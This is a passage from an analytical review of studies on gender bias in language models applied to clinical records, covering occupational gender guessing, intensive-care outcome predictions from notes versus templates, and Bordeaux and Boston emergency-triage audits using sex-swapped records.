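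Exaggeration is easier to show when a model invents many people than when it guesses about one. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models for more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations and compared them with labour statistics. The models mostly gave each occupation a single dominant gender, so the invented workforce was more segregated by gender than the real one. Always choosing the majority gender leaves out the minority in this task, but it would produce the fewest wrong guesses in the Nantes task.

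van der Linden and colleagues also separate exaggerated differences between occupations from a lean towards one group in every occupation. Workforce statistics could justify different guesses for a builder and a secretary, but they can't justify a strong lean towards men in a sample that is 48% women. Llama-3.1-8B had such a lean, which Ngo and colleagues describe as confident and consistent. The masculine labels may have contributed to it, but it remains the clearest sign of bias in these results.

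The model's confidence is also hard to defend. Its score could not exceed 2 without any 1s or 7s, so to reach 2.25 it must have answered "female" or "male", with no "probably" or "possibly", at least a fifth of the time. A few jobs may be segregated enough to justify near-certainty, but manual work as a whole supports only "probably male".

Other models can lean towards women relative to workforce statistics. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write short stories about workers without specifying their gender. Except in heavily male occupations, the model made the workers women more often than US labour statistics would predict. This tendency grew during post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. Compared with the model before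 post-training, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage and 3.14 times as high after the last. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the first stage's training data, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift. Their experiment used a different language, task and model from the Nantes one, so the two results don't conflict, but they make it risky to assume that a newer model would lean male on the Nantes records.

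Whether a model counts as biased can depend on the measure. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models*, measured bias against labour statistics. If *f* is the share of men among the nurses a model invents and *g* is the real share, the bias is (*f* − *g*)/*g*. They excluded answers that left the gender open. A model whose guesses match the labour statistics scores zero on this measure but not on the Nantes score, which is zero only when a model never guesses a gender.

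ChatGLM had the lowest overall gender bias of the five models that Jiang and colleagues tested, at 0.474, compared with 0.776 for the highest. It was also the only one that always assigned a person a gender, which would count against it under the Nantes standard.

Comparing the guesses with the patients' recorded gender would do much to settle the dispute, but Ngo and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the main experiment or for the annotators. If the patients resembled the workforce, guessing "male" for every manual worker would be right about 80% of the time, and guessing "female" for every employee about 75%. A model that came close to these rates would be using occupation about as well as the national figures allow. A model that answered "male" for all 958 patients would be right 52% of the time, which would show that its confidence had no basis.

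The guesses could do harm even if most of them were accurate. A model that classifies every manual worker as a man is wrong about every woman who does manual work. If it then acted on that guess, all the resulting errors would affect those women.

### Whether the guesses matter in clinical use

A hospital has little reason to ask a model to guess a patient's gender, so the guesses matter mainly if they predict how the model behaves in clinical work. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, doubt that "trick tests" can predict behaviour in real use. They use the term for contrived scenarios designed to bring out a simple link between a personal characteristic and a model's output.

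The researchers' standard test gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured whether a male or female word was more likely to come next. They compared the results with those from three writing tasks that were more realistic and covered the same 40 occupations: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. For each task, they measured how far a model was from gender balance, how much it leaned towards men overall, and how closely it followed occupational stereotypes.

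Results on the standard test poorly predicted results on the realistic tasks. Across the nine comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings of the models averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The model that looked least biased on the standard test was never the least biased on the matching realistic measure. The realistic tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

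These comparisons with the standard test covered only seven models, because the test needs word probabilities that the providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral did not make available. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.57 could easily arise by chance, and a moderate real relationship could go undetected. Lum and colleagues therefore claim only that there isn't yet evidence to justify using standard tests as stand-ins for bias in real use. They also tested no medical tasks, so their results can't show that a gender-guessing test is irrelevant to medicine.

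Ngo and colleagues reply that their test can be informative because it uses real patient records instead of isolated sentences. They concede that the task is artificial but consider this necessary for isolating stereotypes. To connect the task with clinical harm, they point to their example of the male patient offered a menstrual diagnosis. They call this an override, meaning that a model's built-in associations prevail over the record, and cite earlier experiments in which models also ignored the gender given in a prompt.

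Real records make the test more relevant, but the low correlations among the realistic tasks weaken this reply. If a model's bias in bedtime stories does little to predict its bias in language exercises, its guesses about patients may do little to predict bias in its diagnoses, even when both are based on the same record. For example, Tsintsiper and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini declined to guess a patient's sex but often gave different diagnoses for the male and female versions of a case.

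The menstrual example shows a different failure from the one the Nantes test measures, because the model's output contradicts a gender given in the record. In the Nantes test no gender is given, and the model infers one from a job or a smoking history. Ngo and colleagues don't report how often the contradiction happened or whether it was more common in models with higher bias scores. They could find out by giving the same nine models a diagnostic task with the patient's sex stated, counting the suggestions that contradict it, and checking whether Llama-3.1-8B makes more of them than the Qwen models.

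## Intensive-care notes compared with filled-in templates

Unlike the Nantes experiments, *DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2025) required language models to make clinical judgements. The researchers presented 1,001 intensive-care patients both as raw admission notes and as short templates, changed one fact at a time, and measured how the models' predictions of death and length of stay moved. In the templates, changing a patient's gender moved the predicted stay by less than four hours on average, far less than changing age or a vital sign did. The published gender results don't compare the two formats, so it is still unknown whether gender matters more in a template than in a full note.

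### Building the note and the template

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It holds tables of data, such as prescriptions and laboratory results, and free-text discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a stay, so the text includes what happened during it. To turn a summary into an admission note, the researchers kept only the sections with information available on admission, such as the present illness, medical history, medication and physical exam.

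The template contains only age, gender, ethnicity and six vital signs. The paper prints extracts from one patient's record in both forms:

| Topic | Raw note | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Blank | 67 |
| Gender | "female", in the account of the present illness | F |
| Heart rate | 94 | 94 |
| Blood pressure | 118/51 | 118/51 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% on five litres of oxygen through a face tent | 94% |
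| Illnesses | Advanced lung cancer; earlier heart attack, bypass surgery and stroke | Gone |
| Medication | At least six drugs | Gone |

The template omits the cancer, which is probably a better guide to this patient's prognosis than anything it keeps. The oxygen reading also means something different in the template. A saturation of 94% is only slightly low in someone breathing ordinary air, but this patient needed extra oxygen to reach it.

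The template takes age, gender and ethnicity from the database's tables, which have them for every patient. Tagliabue and colleagues say the notes can't supply these facts because MIMIC-IV redacts them for privacy. In the printed example, the age is redacted but the word "female" remains. The template is therefore shorter than the note but can also contain facts that the note lacks.

The researchers shuffled the order of the fields before giving a template to a model. Language models can respond to a fact's position as well as its content, so with a fixed order, part of gender's apparent effect might come from its position. Both versions of a gender-swapped pair still need the same order, or the shuffling itself could cause flips.

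### Errors in the extracted values

The researchers had to extract the vital signs from the notes, and they used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to do it. Checking by hand, they found errors in about 5% of the vital signs and none in the demographic facts, which came from the tables. They corrected every error, so the templates in the experiment are more accurate than those a hospital would get from the same software without a manual check.

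At an error rate of 5% per value, about a quarter of templates with all six vital signs will contain at least one mistake, assuming the errors are independent. Some values are also missing, including the temperature for 27% of patients.

In a gender audit, both versions of a pair contain the same error, such as a wrong heart rate, so the error can't by itself create a difference between them. It can still move a patient closer to or further from the point where a small effect of gender changes the prediction. It also undermines comparisons between formats, because the note and the template no longer describe the same patient. It would be more serious if the software made more mistakes in women's notes than in men's, which a single overall error rate can't show.

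### One change at a time

Each altered record differs from the original in one variable. For the woman in the example, one version raises her heart rate from 94 to 120. Tagliabue and colleagues drew five random values from each of four age bands, giving 20 age changes per patient, and sampled the vital signs in a similar way. Gender has only one alternative in this dataset, so each patient has one gender change. The 1,001 gender changes make up 0.6% of the 166,731 altered records.

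Software compared each altered record with its original to confirm that only the intended variable had changed. This works well for a template, where gender is a single letter. In a raw note, the comparison can catch an unwanted edit, but not a "she" or "husband" that the editor missed.

There is one gender change per patient, so the researchers must have swapped everyone, including any patients whose notes contradict the new gender. Among 1,001 adults with an average age of 64, some of the men have probably had prostate cancer and some of the women a hysterectomy. A note that describes a man with a hysterectomy tests how a model handles a contradiction, or perhaps a transgender patient, more than it tests for gender bias. The template doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the medical history. It also leaves out most proxies for gender, so deleting the gender field would hide a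 patient's gender far more thoroughly in a template than in a note.

### Two predictions and how to compare them

The models had to predict whether the patient would die and how long the patient would stay in intensive care. About 7% of the patients died in hospital. The prompt refers to discharge from intensive care, a slightly different outcome, but the mismatch is the same for both versions of a pair. In the 2026 revision of the paper, length of stay has four categories of roughly equal size: 24 to 39 hours, 39 to 59, 59 to 112, and more than 112.

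A label flip occurs when the most probable answer changes. The models give a probability for each possible label rather than sampling words at random, so rerunning the same record should give nearly the same result and the noise floor should be close to zero. However, counting flips misses many changes in the predicted probabilities. If changing a patient's gender raises the predicted risk of death from 10% to 20%, the risk has doubled, but the label does not flip because survival is still more likely.

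To catch such shifts, Tagliabue and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = sum over all labels of *p*(new) × ln[*p*(new) / *p*(original)]

For the patient whose risk doubled, this is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044. It is zero if nothing changes and positive whichever way the risk moves, so it can't show whether the model rated women or men at higher risk. The expected length of stay does show a direction. It is the average stay in each category, weighted by the probability the model gives that category.

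Perplexity can be measured without asking the model a clinical question. It is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so it is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. If changing "male" to "female" raises a note's perplexity, the model in effect predicted a man from the rest of the text. This is closer to gender inference than to a clinical decision, and in a note about prostate cancer the increase would be justified.

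The differences in perplexity were tiny. In the 2025 version of the paper, log-probability per token fell by an average of 0.0008 to 0.0019, depending on the model, which raises perplexity by less than 0.2%. Per-token averages are also a poor way to compare formats. A drop of 1 in total log-probability lowers the average by 0.002 in a 500-token note, but by 0.02 in a 50-token template.

### What changing gender did

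Tagliabue and colleagues released the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The revision covers eight models and reports label flips of up to 23% for gender and ethnicity taken together. It doesn't specify which format the gender results come from, so readers can't compare gender's effect in notes and templates for each model.

The 2025 version is more informative about gender. It tested five models on templates, without extra training for the task. The table shows the average change in expected stay, in days, with the share of flipped labels in brackets. The last column gives the average increase and decrease after a change to a vital sign.

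| Model | Changed to female | Changed to male | Changed to age 18–35 | Changed to age 76–91 | Vital sign changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | −0.13 (0.5%) | +0.14 (1.1%) | −1.03 (19.9%) | +0.52 (4.0%) | +1.09 / −1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.10 (1.8%) | +0.13 (3.8%) | −2.22 (52.2%) | +1.60 (23.2%) | +1.93 / −0.40 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | −0.06 (2.9%) | +0.06 (1.8%) | −2.63 (66.5%) | +0.93 (36.9%) | +2.20 / −0.43 |
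| OpenBioLLM | 0.00 (1%) | +0.01 (2%) | −1.39 (14.6%) | +1.56 (35.5%) | +1.03 / −0.31 |
| Phi-4 | −0.12 (2.2%) | +0.15 (2.5%) | −4.28 (67.4%) | +3.36 (47.8%) | +3.68 / −0.99 |

Four of the five models predicted a shorter stay for a woman than for a man with the same age, ethnicity and vital signs. For OpenBioLLM, one of the two medical models, the difference was not statistically significant. The other medical model, Meditron3-Phi4, had the next smallest shifts. None of the gender shifts exceeded 0.15 days (3.6 hours). Changing a patient's age to young had a larger effect, shortening the expected stay by at least a day in every model.

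The effect of gender was small but very consistent in some models. When patients were changed to women, DeepSeek's predicted stays shortened by an average of 0.13 days, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Given those figures, at least seven in ten predictions must have moved towards a shorter stay, but only one label in 200 changed.

Four models that the researchers had trained further on the length-of-stay task never flipped a label in the templates when gender, age or ethnicity changed, but only because they hardly used the record. They gave practically every patient the same category, which was right 72% of the time because most stays fell into it. Their expected stays were still slightly shorter for women.

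The models without extra training were also poor at the task. They chose the right category for 23% of templates and 16% of raw notes, so a hospital would have had no reason to use them for this purpose. All five are well behind the models available in late 2026. The size of the gender effect may not be the same in a model that does the task well.

### Is a shorter predicted stay wrong?

When a change in vital signs makes a patient sicker, the predicted stay and risk of death should rise, so Tagliabue and colleagues can define a correct direction for the predictions. Changing the patient's gender implies no correct direction, but they still describe the result as "underprediction" for women and say that it mirrors known societal biases.

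The evidence doesn't establish that the predicted stays for women are too short, because those for men could be too long instead. The database records how long each patient stayed, so researchers could check whether the predictions underestimate women's stays more than men's.

It is hard to say how a patient's gender should affect the predicted risk of death. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), whose method of building admission notes *DeVisE* follows, switched the gender word and all pronouns in 20 raw notes. The predicted risk of death was 5% higher on average for the male versions, which the researchers considered medically reasonable. But *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) reports that 13.1% of women admitted to intensive care died, compared with 12.4% of men.

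Those figures don't prove the 2021 model wrong, because the women may have been sicker when they arrived. The same analysis estimates that a woman needed a 5.1% risk of dying to be admitted to intensive care, while a man needed only 4.5%. Unequal admission decisions are one possible reason, though the analysis also considers innocent ones, such as women arriving more often when the unit is nearly full. A model trained on such data could learn a real difference in death rates that is weak evidence of how gender itself affects otherwise identical patients.

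### What the template gains and loses

In the 2025 results, only the vital signs allow a comparison between formats. In models without extra training, changes to vital signs that lengthened the predicted stay did so by an average of 0.11 days in raw notes and 1.99 days in templates, about 18 times as much. Changes that shortened the predicted stay had about six times as much effect in templates as in raw notes. But predictions moved in the medically expected direction less often in templates (37% of changes) than in raw notes (43%).

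The likely reason is that a template gives a model little other information. A heart rate of 120 is one of nine facts in a template, but in a full note it appears alongside lung cancer and a page of history. If gender behaves like a vital sign, its effect of a few hours in the templates would shrink to almost nothing in a full note. It might not shrink that much, because a note can repeat the patient's gender in every "she" and "her", and the medical history may give the model more stereotypes to apply.

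A template is therefore good for detecting whether a model responds to gender at all, because only gender varies and the pair stays consistent. It is a poor guide to how much that response would matter for a model that reads whole notes on a ward. The same limitation applies to the triage cases Young and Matthews built from fields, at least where the model in use would also receive a nurse's note.

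Even the vital-sign comparison can't isolate the effect of structure, because the template is both more structured and much shorter than the note. The French format comparison kept more of the content constant. To do that here, researchers could put the template's nine facts into a plain sentence ("The patient is a 67-year-old white woman with a heart rate of 94 ..."), or add fields for diagnoses and medication to the template. If the sentence and the original template gave the same gender effect, while the longer template gave a smaller one, the difference between notes and templates would come from the missing context rather than the format.

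## Emergency triage in Bordeaux: the sex field and the wording of the note

The template experiment did not show whether a patient's gender matters more as a structured field or as wording in a note. Emergency records from Bordeaux University Hospital contain both. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) changed the two together and then one at a time. With both changed, the female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent triage score. Far more scores changed when the field and the note were tested separately, but most of those changes probably occurred because these tests left out part of the record, not because of gender.

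The researchers are more interested in the nurses than in the model that learned to copy their decisions. A model trained on a nurse's past decisions can score the same patient once as a woman and once as a man, a comparison that is impossible with the nurse herself or himself. In an earlier study of the same hospital, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) took this idea from tests for hiring discrimination, which commonly compare matched candidates.

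### Training a model to copy the nurses

The method uses two language models. The first learns to predict the score a nurse gave. The second rewrites each record with the patient's sex reversed. The first model then scores both versions, and the researchers compare the scores.

The records come from adult visits between 2016 and 2021. The researchers left out patients with a score of 1, who need resuscitation and leave a nurse little room for judgement, so the scores run from 2 to 5. They also left out patients whose complaint or history was specific to one sex, which they found by searching the notes for 33 words and word fragments, including "prostat" and "grossesse" (pregnancy). Some fragments also occur in unrelated words, such as "uter" in "chuter" (to fall) and "peni" in "penicilline" typed without its accent. Losing a few patients of both sexes this way probably matters little.

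That left 144,888 visits, which the researchers split at random into halves of 72,444. They trained Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, on one half and used the other for the audit.

To measure agreement with the nurses they used quadratically weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the model's and the nurses' scores) / (the same sum expected if the two sets of scores were matched at random)

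A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a two-level error counts four times as much as a one-level error. Mistral NeMo reached 0.718. Published studies of human experts who triage the same patients report kappas between 0.61 and 0.81, so the model agreed with the recorded scores about as well as one expert agrees with another. Its score was within one level of the nurse's 98.9% of the time, only slightly more often than a much simpler program that counts words, which managed 97.8% with a kappa of only 0.50.

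A model can agree with nurses and still triage patients incorrectly. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a separate evaluation of triage models, notes that the scores in the US database MIMIC-IV are nurses' first assessments and prone to mistakes. Reproducing those mistakes is not a defect in a model meant to copy nurses. But kappa can't show whether the model also copied how nurses treat men and women, because an effect that changes the triage score of one patient in a hundred would barely change the overall agreement.

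### Checking the rewritten records

Mistral Small, a larger model with 24 billion parameters, rewrote the notes. It was instructed to replace references to the patient's sex with references to the opposite sex, without translating the text or correcting spelling mistakes. The prompt included worked examples of how nouns, pronouns and grammatical agreement should change.

Two of the researchers, a doctoral student and an emergency physician, then read 500 of the French rewrites and 250 from MIMIC-IV. They graded each as correct, incomplete or failed. They agreed on 494 of the French records and 248 of the US ones, and neither graded any record as failed.

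This is reassuring about gross errors, such as invented symptoms, but less informative about small ones. The researchers report how often they agreed, but not how many records they both graded "incomplete". That grade also covered both missed pronouns and altered medical details. A missed pronoun would weaken the swap and probably make the measured effect too small, while an altered detail could change the score for reasons unrelated to gender.

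A second check compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with the same meaning should have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, giving a cosine similarity close to 1. The average similarity was 0.9996 for the US notes and 0.9694 for the French ones. Guerra-Adames and colleagues attribute the lower French figure to grammatical agreement, which forces more changes in each note. That explanation is plausible, but a measure this coarse could miss a changed digit in a dose.

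The main result contains a better check on the rewriting. Changing a man to a woman mostly moved the scores in the opposite direction from changing a woman to a man. If the second model's style had affected the scores, they should have shifted the same way in both cases.

### A difference of about one point

Out of every 1,000 men's records rewritten as women's, about 49 received a less urgent score and 36 a more urgent one, a net shift of 13 towards less urgent. Out of every 1,000 women's records rewritten as men's, 38 became less urgent and 46 more urgent, a net shift of 8 the other way. (One table in the 2025 version of the paper attaches some of these figures to the wrong direction, but the breakdown by triage level makes clear which belongs where.)

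Both net shifts measure the difference between being recorded as a woman and as a man, each in a different group of patients. Their average, weighted by group size, is 1.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). In total, 8.4% of predictions changed, but most changes cancelled out and some may be noise.

The first version of the paper added the two shifts instead of averaging them, so it counted the effect twice and reported 2.1 points. Guerra-Adames and colleagues used that figure to calculate that more than 200,000 patients a year in France would receive a less urgent score. The abstract of the 2026 revision gives the corrected figure of 1.1 points and omits the national estimate.

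The researchers repeated the procedure on 76,432 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, in English and with scores from 1 to 4. The female version was 2.2 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent score. This figure is again a correction, because the original 4.4 was doubled. The share of predictions that changed was 28.2%, compared with 8.4% in Bordeaux.

The US model agreed with nurses less well, with a kappa of about 0.60. When a model makes less certain predictions, more patients fall near the boundary between two scores, so any edit, including a change of sex, will change more scores. It would therefore be rash to conclude that nurses in Boston are twice as biased.

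The size of the effect also depends on the model and the selection of records. The French medical research institute Inserm published the first results from Bordeaux, which came from an earlier model. According to Inserm's *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), about 5% of women were classed as less critical and 1.8% as more critical, compared with 2.9% and 3.7% of men. The two net shifts average roughly two percentage points, nearly double the later estimate for the same hospital. The direction of the effect has been stable across these studies.

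### Which patients the difference affects

An average of 1.1 points hides larger differences at particular levels. The table groups the Bordeaux pairs by the score of the original record.

| Original score | Man to woman: less urgent | Man to woman: more urgent | Woman to man: less urgent | Woman to man: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9% | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
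| 4 | 1.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 9.0% |

The zeros are unavoidable, because 2 was the most urgent score available and 5 the least.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues draw attention to level 3, where the odds of moving to a more urgent score were 0.62 times as high for men's records rewritten as women's as for women's records rewritten as men's. But this odds ratio can't be calculated at level 2, where no such move exists. The largest gap in the table is in the first row, which covers the patients a delay could harm most. Nearly one in ten of the men's records in that row lost their urgent score when rewritten as women's, compared with about one in twenty of the women's records rewritten as men's.

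At level 5 the pattern reversed, and changing the patient from a man to a woman was more likely to make the score more urgent. The model seems to move women towards the middle of the scale rather than only down it.

Nurses' own decisions show a similar pattern. In *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs*, Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues analysed the recorded scores from 273,151 visits to the same hospital, adjusting for the patient's age and the nurse's sex. Men's odds of getting a 3 instead of a 2 were 0.81 times women's, so men got the more urgent score more often. Their odds of getting a 5 instead of a 4 were 1.20 times women's.

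Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues warn that these differences don't show that anyone received the wrong score, since men and women may arrive with different problems. That explanation doesn't apply to the swapped pairs, because both versions describe the same symptoms. The two analyses broadly match, which is the best reason to think that the model learned its pattern from the hospital's records rather than from its earlier training on general text.

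A direct test of this gives weaker support for the same conclusion. The researchers trained a smaller model from scratch, only on Bordeaux records. Moves to a less urgent score were more common when men became women than the reverse, by 1.1 points for Mistral NeMo and 1.0 for the smaller model. The models differed more on moves to a more urgent score, where the gap was 1.0 point for Mistral NeMo and only 0.4 for the smaller model, whose confidence interval reached zero. General training may therefore have contributed to the bias, but the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

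### Changing only the note or only the sex field

If a record's sex field reads "F" but its note describes "un homme de 50 ans" (a man of 50), the record contradicts itself, which is a problem for an audit. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues tested the field or the note alone, they avoided this contradiction by leaving out the other.

In the table below, a positive net shift means that scores became less urgent more often than they became more urgent.

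| What changed | What was missing | Predictions that changed | Net shift, man to woman | Net shift, woman to man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field and note | Nothing | 8.4% | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Note only | Sex field | 18.7% | −10.3 | −12.3 |
| Field only | Note | 31.9% | +3.8 | +3.8 |

On the flip rates alone, the sex field appears to affect the model more than the wording does, and changing either one appears to affect it more than changing both. The second result is odd, because changing both presents the patient consistently as the other sex, which should have at least as much effect as changing only one.

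Scores became more urgent in the note-only test and less urgent in the field-only test, whichever way the patient's gender was swapped. Guerra-Adames and colleagues read these net shifts as evidence that the field and the wording push predictions in opposite directions. That describes the signs accurately, but it is hard to see how gender could produce them. If describing a patient as a woman makes the score less urgent, then describing a woman as a man should make it more urgent.

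Something other than gender must have moved the scores, and comparing the two swaps separates it out. If the man-to-woman shift is *a* and the woman-to-man shift is *b*, the part common to both is their average, (*a* + *b*)/2, and the part that reverses with the direction of the swap is half their difference, (*a* − *b*)/2.

| What changed | Shift common to both swaps | Shift that reverses with gender |
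|---|---|---|
| Field and note | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| Note only | −11.3 | +1.0 |
| Field only | +3.8 | 0 |

The rewriting can't be responsible for the large common shift in the note-only test, because the test of both sources also changed the wording and its common shift was only a quarter of a point. The other two tests differ from that one because part of the record was missing.

Leaving a source out of both versions of a pair would matter little, because the loss would affect both scores and largely cancel out. The most likely explanation is that the researchers compared the model's score for each incomplete, altered record with its score for the complete original. The 31.9% would then mostly measure the effect of removing the nurse's description of the patient, which would probably change many scores.

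Once the common shift is removed, the wording of the note accounts for about one point, nearly all of the main effect, and the sex field alone has no measurable effect. This estimate is rough because it assumes that losing a source shifts men's and women's scores by the same amount. The common shifts are as large as 11 points, so even a small departure from this assumption would outweigh a one-point effect. Guerra-Adames and colleagues conclude instead that the gender difference emerges mainly when the model has both sources, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

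The wording may matter more because French grammar can make a note repeat the patient's sex many times. To test this, the researchers could remove the sex field from both versions of each record and compare the two scores, then restore the field, remove the note and compare again. A third run, with the field left in and the note rewritten in neutral French, would show whether the field's single letter is enough to produce the effect when all the other information is present.

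### Retraining on neutral records

Young and Matthews removed gender only from the prompt, which leaves in place whatever a model learned about men and women during training. Guerra-Adames and colleagues went further with the US data by neutralising the records and retraining the triage model on them, so it could not learn to connect an explicit gender marker with a score.

After neutralisation, the difference between the average predicted scores for men and women fell from 0.033 of a triage level to 0.0005. Agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from a kappa of 0.603 to 0.627. This is useful evidence for a hospital worried that a model needs a patient's sex to triage well, at least for patients without sex-specific conditions. The researchers had already excluded pregnant patients and others for whom the information matters most.

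The 0.033 and the 0.0005 are differences between groups of patients. The researchers compared the women who came to the emergency department with the men who came, using each person's neutralised record. Comparing swapped versions of one record would not work here, because neutralising the records of Mrs Carter and an otherwise identical Mr Carter makes them the same text. The model would give both the same score, so the flip rate would be zero, apart from noise, however the model treated real women.

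The men and women in the sample are different people with different illnesses, which makes the figure harder to interpret. If the men were slightly sicker, a fair model would score them as slightly more urgent on average, and a gap of zero would be a fault. The neutral records also still contain proxies for sex, such as medication and medical history, so the model could in principle treat women differently even without pronouns. A difference in severity and a difference in treatment by the model could cancel out in the average.

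The paired test on the same US database also suggests that the gap fell to almost zero partly by chance. In that test, the female version of a record scored on average 0.022 of a level higher than the male version. If explicit markers caused that much of the original 0.033 gap, removing them should have left about 0.011, the part due to differences between the patients themselves. With a test set of about 38,000 records, chance can easily move the gap between two group averages by 0.01, so the result is compatible with a true remaining gap of that size. Retraining also produces a somewhat different model each time, which may fully explain the small rise in kappa.

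The fall from 0.033 is too large to dismiss in this way. It supports the researchers' conclusion that the difference depends mostly on explicit gender markers, and that proxies matter less than the Nantes guesses about manual workers might suggest. A model can evidently have the information to guess a patient's gender but make little use of it in triage.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues report the retraining only for the US records, and the result may not hold in Bordeaux. French notes need much heavier rewriting than English ones, and a single missed feminine ending is enough to reveal the patient's sex. Neutralising the training half alone would mean rewriting 72,444 notes. The researchers' checks covered swapping gendered forms, which is easier in French than neutralising them because every masculine form has a feminine counterpart but often no neutral one.

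### From the record to the bedside

In Bordeaux, the average difference between the female and male versions was 0.011 of a triage level, equivalent to moving about one patient in ninety by one level. Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider it unlikely to be clinically meaningful for any individual. With more than 70,000 pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, so a narrow confidence interval does not show that the difference is important. In the revised paper, they present the work as a feasibility study whose findings concern what the records contain and need confirmation from clinicians before anyone treats them as evidence of how nurses behave. This is a much weaker claim than in the first version of the paper, where they held that current triage practice "systematically" disadvantages women.

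The retreat is justified, because a model can learn a gender difference from nurses whose scores aren't influenced by gender. A triage nurse sees how pale a patient is and hears how they are breathing, but much of this never reaches the record. If, among patients with the same written complaint, the men look worse on arrival, perhaps because they put off coming, a nurse who responds only to how ill each patient looks will give the men more urgent scores. The model has the sex field but not the nurse's observations, so it will learn to rate men with this complaint as more urgent. Swapping the field will then produce the result that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found, even if no nurse treated two identical patients differently.

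The swap can also underestimate bias. The nurse who assigns the score also writes the note. If she takes a woman's pain less seriously and writes "mild discomfort" where she would have written "severe pain" for a man, the swap changes the pronouns but keeps "mild discomfort". Both versions will then get the same low score, so this bias isn't measured. The 1.1 points could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of bias in the nurses' decisions.

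Guerra-Adames and colleagues offer some evidence that the model learned more than a chance pattern in the data. In the earlier Bordeaux study, the difference was larger when the nurse was a woman and when patients reported more pain, and it shrank as nurses gained experience. In the revision, the pattern also varies with whether nurse and patient are the same sex. Biased judgement could explain this, and experience would plausibly reduce such bias. But experienced nurses may also write fuller notes, which would make the model less likely to rely on the patient's sex.

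*Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of more than 30,000 visits to a hospital in Jerusalem, found no clinically meaningful difference in how long men and women waited to be triaged. That wait ends before the nurse assigns a score, so nurses could still score men and women differently. A more direct test would be to ask several nurses to rescore the same Bordeaux records, with the sex reversed in half of them, and check whether their scores change as the model's did.

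## Triage from structured fields with name and gender removed

The Bordeaux tests of the sex field and the note were hard to interpret because each left out part of the record. EQUITRIAGE used simpler records made up only of labelled fields, with the patient's name, age and gender on the first line. When Young and Matthews deleted that line from both versions of 9,346 gender-swapped pairs, Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, DeepSeek-V3.1's stayed near 12%, and Nemotron-3-Super's rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. They conclude that the value of blinding depends on the model. But deleting the line should have made the two versions of each pair identical, in which case the remaining flips reflect each model's instability rather than gender.

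### The records and the prompts

The records come from emergency visits to the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. Young and Matthews balanced the sample across the five triage levels and eight types of complaint. The database contains no names, so they added invented first names that matched each patient's gender and recorded race, drawing on 20 names for each combination. One of their printed examples looks like this, with the medical terms put into plain English:

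| Field | Original | Gender-swapped | Both versions after blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Keisha, 59-year-old female | DeShawn, 59-year-old male | Gone |
| Chief complaint | Abdominal pain, rapid breathing | Same | Same |
| Vital signs | Heart rate 78, breathing rate 46 and three others | Same | Same |
| History | Pain level: 8 | Same | Same |
| Medications | None reported | Same | Same |

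The record contains much less information than a triage nurse would have. It doesn't include how the patient looks, whether she can walk or when the pain began. Young and Matthews therefore describe their audit as a test of scoring from text, which is only part of triage.

Five models scored every record at temperature zero under four conditions. The plain prompt asked the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and give a score from 1 to 5. A second prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third told the model to ignore demographics. The fourth condition used the plain prompt with the blinded record.

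### Which version came off worse

With the plain prompt, flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. Young and Matthews also report the direction of the flips, as the number of pairs where the female version got the less urgent score divided by the number where the male version did. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15. It scored the two versions differently in about 1,120 pairs. The female version got the less urgent score in about 765 of these and the male version in about 355, a split that chance alone would almost never produce.

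The ratio is hard to compare across models because random flips go both ways equally often and pull it towards 1. The net shift avoids this problem. It is the percentage of pairs in which the woman fared worse minus the percentage in which the man did, which equals *F*(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) for a flip rate *F* and a ratio *r*.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | Net shift against women (percentage points) |
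|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 |
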